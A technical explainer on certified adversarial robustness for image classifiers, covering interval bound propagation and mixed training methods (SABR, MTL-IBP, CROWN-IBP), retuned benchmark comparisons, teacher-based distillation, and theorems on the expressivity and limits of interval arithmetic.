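The tightness account doesn't explain why training on tighter bounds fails. Tighter bounds should restrict the weights less and so leave the network more capacity. Training methods that mix in attacks do get higher certified accuracy at lower tightness, provided that a precise verifier checks the result. Something must therefore prevent training on tighter bounds alone from using this extra capacity, most plausibly the difficulty of the optimisation.

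If so, a tighter bound might still help at the start of training, when intervals are widest. Gowal and colleagues proposed using one in 2018. CROWN-IBP does this by shifting weight from a linear bound to intervals as the radius grows. Jovanović and colleagues report that this combination often beats plain interval training. In Shi and colleagues' 160-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, however, a faster version of CROWN-IBP had a certified error of 69.67%, compared with 67.01% for plain interval training.

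## What accuracy do interval-certified networks give up, and must they?

Interval training makes a network's robustness provable, but the network misclassifies many more unperturbed images. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) contrasts the best ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, which exceed 95% accuracy, with Gowal and colleagues' network for perturbations of up to 8/255, which reaches 49.49%.

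Intervals account for at most part of the difference. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a seven-layer convolutional network on PGD attacks at the same radius, and it reached a clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) of 78.16%. Networks of the same design that can also be certified reach about 55%. At 2/255 the two figures are about 88% and 80%. Requiring a proof therefore lowers clean accuracy by roughly 23 points at the larger radius and 8 at the smaller one, on top of the accuracy lost by making the network resist attacks.

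Interval training loses the extra accuracy because it tightens its bounds by suppressing opposing paths. In a network with no opposing paths, brightening a given pixel would either always raise a given logit or always lower it, whatever the rest of the image shows. This is a severe limit for classifying photographs, where the same object may appear light on dark or dark on light. Real interval-trained networks keep some opposing paths, but the training loss penalises them at every training image, including images that a more precise verifier could have certified anyway.

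### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

More recent methods reduce this pressure by combining interval bounds with attacks. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, propagates a smaller box. It runs PGD to find a harmful point, then centres a box on that point with a half-width that is a chosen fraction of $\epsilon$. If the box would extend outside the allowed set, SABR moves the centre inwards. It then computes the usual interval loss on this box.

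On the worked network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the most harmful change for class C lowers $x_2$ to 0.1. With a half-width of 0.02, SABR moves the centre to (0.6, 0.12), so the small box has $x_1$ between 0.58 and 0.62 and $x_2$ between 0.10 and 0.14. The hidden intervals are [0.68, 0.76] and [0.44, 0.52], and the bound for C is

$$-2(0.68) + 2(0.52) + 0.1 = -0.22.$$

The full box gave a bound of 0.1, while the true worst-case margin is −0.3, so the error was 0.4. The small box has a fifth of the half-width, which reduces the error to a fifth, or 0.08. The push against opposing paths also falls to a fifth, because it is proportional to the half-widths of the hidden units.

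MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, keeps the full box but gives its loss less weight:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{interval}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{attack}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the ordinary loss at the point that PGD finds. A related method, CC-IBP, averages the margins instead of the losses and then applies cross-entropy once. All three methods have a setting that raises the loss continuously from that of pure attack training to that of pure interval training, a property that *Expressive Losses* calls expressivity.

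The best weights on the interval loss are often small. Melis and colleagues varied the weight in their mixed loss between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered the weight, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed.

### Why the certificate has to come after training

The pure interval loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a value below $\ln 2$ proves that an input is safe. A mixed loss below $\ln 2$ does not prove this, because part of it comes from a search that can miss the worst point.

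The one-input network from the first section shows this. With the true logit at 1.5, its worst-case margin is 0.5 and the interval bound is 1.5, but PGD can get stuck at $x = -1$, where the margin is −0.5. With two classes, the loss at margin $m$ is $\ln(1 + e^m)$, which gives 0.47 at the point that PGD found, 0.97 at the true worst case and 1.70 for the interval bound. MTL-IBP with $\alpha = 0.1$ then has a loss of

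$$0.1 \times 1.70 + 0.9 \times 0.47 \approx 0.60.$$

This is below both the true worst-case loss and $\ln 2$, although the network is vulnerable. SABR with a half-width of 0.1 would propagate the interval [−1, −0.8] and get a margin bound of −0.5. That bound is valid for the interval but does not cover the attack at $x = 1$, which lies outside it.

After training, a sound verifier must therefore check each test image over the full ball. Plain intervals are often too loose for this, because training no longer forces them to be tight. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the MTL-IBP network in *Expressive Losses* had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with CROWN-type linear bounds and 63.24% with branch and bound. Nearly a fifth of its certificates depended on the slower method. At 8/255 the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%, so the choice of verifier mattered much less.

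Such checks are slow. Kaulen and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image, and verifying about ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the ranking of the best networks unchanged. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than raise time limits to gain a few more certificates.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

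These methods can all trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a comparison of one network per method depends on the trade-off each author chose. The benchmark CTBench (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) made the comparison fairer by training all methods in one code base and searching a grid of settings for each. But it tuned only for certified accuracy, which sometimes lowered clean accuracy a great deal.

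Kaulen and colleagues compared the methods along the whole trade-off. For each method, they looked for the Pareto front, the networks that no other network beats on one measure without losing on the other. An automatic search chose the settings, including the learning rate, schedule length, training radius and weight on each loss. They ran the search three times for each method and benchmark, training 100 networks per run. They scored the networks with fast bounds during the search, then ran the exact verifier $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN only on those on the resulting front. All the networks used the seven-layer design of Shi and colleagues.

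The table shows one retuned network per method next to the closest CTBench result. All figures are percentages, and the TinyImageNet radius is 1/255.

| Benchmark | Training | CTBench, clean | CTBench, certified | Retuned, clean | Retuned, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals | 67.49 | 55.99 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 76.33 | 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 80.15 | 64.44 |
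| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals | 48.51 | 35.28 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 32.59 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet | Intervals | 26.77 | 19.82 | 32.12 | 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 | 22.14 | 30.82 | 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 | 20.96 | 42.10 | 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 27.73 | 39.75 | 30.67 |

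Kaulen and colleagues conclude that recent progress is smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially at larger radii. At 8/255, all four methods certify about 35% of the images, and each contributes to the combined front. MTL-IBP's advantage over plain intervals in clean accuracy shrinks from 5.8 points to 3.2. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, plain intervals certify 94.00%, slightly more than any newer method in the study.

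At small radii the result is more mixed. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, retuning cuts MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy from 7.3 points to 3.6, but its lead over plain intervals stays at about 8.5 points. On TinyImageNet the newer methods gain from retuning, and SABR's lead over plain intervals grows from about 1 point to almost 6. Kaulen and colleagues say that improvements at small radii are larger than people had assumed. The older papers therefore overstated some gains and understated others, because they had not tuned any of the methods fully.

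Much of what the older methods recovered came from the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. Gowal and colleagues gave this loss a weight $\kappa$ that falls during training, but later work often dropped the loss. The settings found in the search tended to include it again, with larger weights and longer schedules than in earlier work.

These figures are probably a little too high. Like most work in this field, the study chose its settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a separate validation set, the fronts were lower at 2/255 for every method, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They also trained each candidate only once during the search, which favours lucky runs, and they treat differences below half a point as noise. Relying on the fast bounds may also have led to some poor choices in the search. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation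 between the fast score and the final certified accuracy was only 0.33 among the networks on the front.

### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

A network trained only on adversarial examples has good clean accuracy, but almost none of its predictions can be certified. Two papers from 2026 use such a network as a teacher for a certifiable student with the same architecture.

De Palma adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss that pulls the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. The penalty mixes the student's values at the attacked image with its interval limits, in the same proportions as the rest of the loss. Over six runs at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point and certified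 accuracy hardly changed.

On the first 500 test images at 2/255, branch and bound certified 1.2% for the teacher and 64.4% for the student, so the student's certificates could not have come from the teacher. Teachers trained only on clean images gave worse results, so the student seems to benefit from features that resist attacks.

AD-CERT, a method from Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher's output probabilities instead. It replaces the attack loss in the mixture with a measure of how far the student's probabilities at the attacked image are from the teacher's at the original image. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling however large the true class's lead grows. A teacher that gives 60% to "cat" and 30% to "dog" sets a finite target for the difference between the student's logits for those classes, $\ln(0.6/0.3) \approx 0.69$. Larger leads usually need larger weights, which also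 widen the intervals, so a finite target may make certification easier.

On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reaches 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy at radius 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, it reaches 40.06% and 28.19%. Melis and colleagues call these results the state of the art for ReLU networks, but they compare them with the CTBench figures. Compared with the retuned networks of Kaulen and colleagues, AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about half a point at either radius. On TinyImageNet, a retuned MTL-IBP network without a teacher has nearly the same clean accuracy as AD-CERT and 2.5 points higher certified accuracy.

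In De Palma's repeated runs, a teacher appears to help when everything else stays fixed. It is less clear whether a teacher adds anything beyond careful tuning, since the teacher-based methods have not been through the same search. The two teacher methods are also hard to rank. When Melis and colleagues reran De Palma's method at 2/255 with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy was 59.80%, about five points below the value De Palma had reported.

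### Networks with built-in limits

Another approach limits how fast the outputs can change. In a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no logit can change by more than the largest change in any input coordinate. At radius $\epsilon$, the attack margin can then rise by at most $2\epsilon$, so a lead of more than $2\epsilon$ at the original image is enough to certify the prediction.

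SortNet, the best known design of this kind, sorts values inside the network instead of applying ReLUs. In the figures Melis and colleagues collected, it reaches 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is about 4.5 points higher than that of the best interval-trained ReLU network, with similar clean accuracy. At small radii it falls well behind, with certified accuracy of 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

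De Palma takes SortNet's lead at 8/255 as a sign that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at large radii. The results of Kaulen and colleagues are consistent with this, since four training methods all stopped near 35% over hundreds of trials. But these experiments can't show whether better networks exist.

### Can a network be both accurate and easy for intervals?

The same function can be easy or hard for intervals, depending on how the network computes it. Take a function that equals 1 up to $x = 0$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $x = 1$, and stays there. Two networks compute it exactly:

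$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)).$$

For $x$ between 0 and 2, interval propagation gives [−1, 2] for the first network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second. The second network uses $x$ only once, so it has no related terms that interval propagation would treat as independent.

Baader and colleagues use a similar pair to introduce a general theorem. Let $\Gamma$ be a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs and $f$ a continuous function from $\Gamma$ to the real numbers. For every $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network $n$ such that, for every box $[a, b]$ in $\Gamma$,

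$$[l + \delta,\; u - \delta] \;\subseteq\; n^\sharp([a, b]) \;\subseteq\; [l - \delta,\; u + \delta].$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the minimum and maximum of $f$ over the box, and $n^\sharp([a, b])$ is the output interval that plain interval propagation computes. The same network works for every box.

Certification uses the inclusion on the right. Suppose a classifier is truly robust, and let $f$ be its attack margin for one target. Wherever the worst-case value of $f$ is below $-\delta$, the new network's interval bound is below zero. Some network therefore matches the original classifier to within $\delta$ and has interval certificates for almost all the images on which the original is safe.

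The proof cuts $f$ into horizontal slices of height $\delta/2$ and builds a small network for each slice. A final clipping step keeps each small network's output between 0 and 1, even in interval arithmetic, so no slice can add an error larger than its height. For any box, most slices lie entirely above or below the values that $f$ takes there, and interval arithmetic handles those slices exactly. At most four slices contribute to the error, two at each end of the interval.

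Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to almost every activation function in use. They require only that copies of the function can be combined into one that never decreases and levels off at two different values. For ReLU, the combination is

$$s(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)),$$

which is 0 up to $z = -1$, rises to 1 at $z = 0$ and stays there.

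### Three points that intervals cannot fully certify

Two years after the approximation theorem, the same three researchers published a result that seems to conflict with it. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) considered three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, where a network's output should be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be safe at every radius below 1. They proved that no feed-forward ReLU network of any shape has interval certificates for all three points at all of these radii.

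For a network with one hidden layer, the proof is short. Suppose such a network existed. Its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be exactly zero at −1 and at 1. The output is a constant plus a sum of terms, one for each hidden unit:

$$f(x) = d + g_1(x) + \dots + g_n(x).$$

The average of unit $i$'s values at the two ends is $\tfrac12\big(g_i(-1) + g_i(1)\big)$. These averages and $d$ add up to $\tfrac12\big(f(-1) + f(1)\big) = 0$. Each $g_i$ is continuous and monotone, so it equals this endpoint average at some point $p_i$ strictly between −1 and 1.

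Let $\epsilon$ be the largest of the distances $|p_i|$, which is below 1. On the interval $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$, every unit reaches its average value, though at different inputs. Interval arithmetic treats these values as if they could occur together, so the output interval contains 0 and radius $\epsilon$ cannot be certified. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $1 - |x|$, the two points $p_i$ are ½ and −½, so intervals certify the middle point only below a radius of ½, half the true value. Mirman and colleagues extend the argument to deeper networks by induction over the network's operations.

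### Why the theorems agree

The approximation theorem allows an error of $\delta$, while the three-point theorem requires a certificate at every radius up to the boundary, where the true output shrinks to zero. A single network shows both effects. With the step function $s$ from above and a steepness $k$, let

$$f(x) = s\big(k(x + 1) - \tfrac12\big) + s\big(k(1 - x) - \tfrac12\big) - \tfrac32.$$

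The first step rises around −1 and the second falls around 1. On $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$ with $\epsilon$ close to 1, each step is at least the smaller of 1 and $\tfrac12 + k(1 - \epsilon)$. The lower limit of the output is therefore positive when $k(1 - \epsilon)$ exceeds ¼, so intervals certify the middle point at every radius below $1 - 1/(4k)$. They certify the outer points at every radius below 1. With $k = 25$, they certify all three points at every radius below 0.99. Increasing $k$ moves this limit closer to 1 without reaching it.

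The three-point result gives little support to Mirman and colleagues' claim that their theorem explains the low certified accuracies seen in practice. Benchmarks use one fixed radius, while the theorem concerns radii that approach half the distance between examples of different classes. At a radius of 8/255, the theorem would matter for two photographs only if no pixel differed by much more than 16/255, and photographs of different objects nearly always differ by more than that in some pixel.

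Their second theorem does apply at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1, and networks that output exactly the label at each point. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, no such network has interval certificates of radius $\alpha$ for $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points. At a radius of ½, nine points are too many. In one hidden layer, a ReLU that has switched on stays on for all larger inputs, so each change of direction needs another unit to cancel the slopes of the earlier ones. Interval analysis adds up the absolute values of these slopes, even though the slopes themselves cancel in the true output.

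A second hidden layer removes this obstacle. Steps like $s$ level off, so a network can place one steep step halfway between each pair of neighbouring points. For any fixed $\alpha$ below 1, steep enough steps are all flat within $\alpha$ of every point, and interval bounds are exact there. Mirman and colleagues also prove that one hidden layer is always enough to classify such points robustly when interval certificates are not required, so requiring them increases the depth a network needs.

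### Exact analysis and tighter relaxations

Requiring interval analysis to be exact, with no $\delta$, creates other limits. For example, no ReLU network for $|x|$ meets this requirement. The function equals 1 at both −1 and 1, so by the argument above, every such network has some smaller interval inside $[-1, 1]$ on which the computed range still includes 1, although $|x|$ stays below 1 there.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines whether tighter relaxations share this limit. It shows that they allow exact analysis of a larger class of functions of one variable. For example, the triangle relaxation is exact for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $|x|$. Tighter relaxations can also allow exponentially larger sets of networks that encode the same function, so training should have more solutions to find.

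It is impossible to construct ReLU networks for multivariate, convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions that can be analysed exactly, even with the most precise relaxation that treats each neuron alone. This must refer to the class as a whole, since intervals are exact for $x_1 + x_2$. For example, the larger of two inputs can be encoded as $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible output is 1, but this encoding gives an upper bound of 2 with intervals and 1.5 with triangles. These results are consistent with the approximation theorem, which does not guarantee an exact range.

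### How hard are such networks to find?

The approximation theorem gives no useful upper bound on the size of the network. Its proof uses a grid over the input space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so even two grid points per value would give $2^{3072}$ points.

Wang and colleagues show that no construction can avoid this kind of difficulty in general. They consider a network with inputs and output between 0 and 1, and ask for its lowest and highest output to within $\delta$. If $\delta$ is at least ½, the task is trivial, because answering ½ for both is always close enough. For any smaller $\delta$, they prove that the problem is $\Delta_2$-intermediate, which makes it strictly harder than the NP-complete problems, assuming that coNP is not contained in NP. ($\Delta_2$ is a complexity class that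 contains both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.)

If there were an efficient way to rewrite any network so that intervals are nearly exact, we could solve this problem by rewriting the network and running one interval pass. Under that assumption, therefore, no efficient rewriting method exists, even for someone who already has a robust network. But this result concerns the worst case over all networks. Training does not have to reproduce a given function, and it may find a different one that is just as accurate and easier to bound.

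De Palma's attack-trained teacher at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 78.16%. By the approximation theorem, some ReLU network has essentially the same clean accuracy and interval certificates for almost every image on which the teacher is truly safe. The teacher is truly safe on at most 41.62% of images, its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The exact share is unknown, because branch and bound certified none of the first 500 images within its time limit. Interval arithmetic by itself therefore does not force the drop from 78% to 55%. According to Baader and colleagues (2019), if training fails to find the better network, the trained one lacked the capacity or the optimiser did not succeed.
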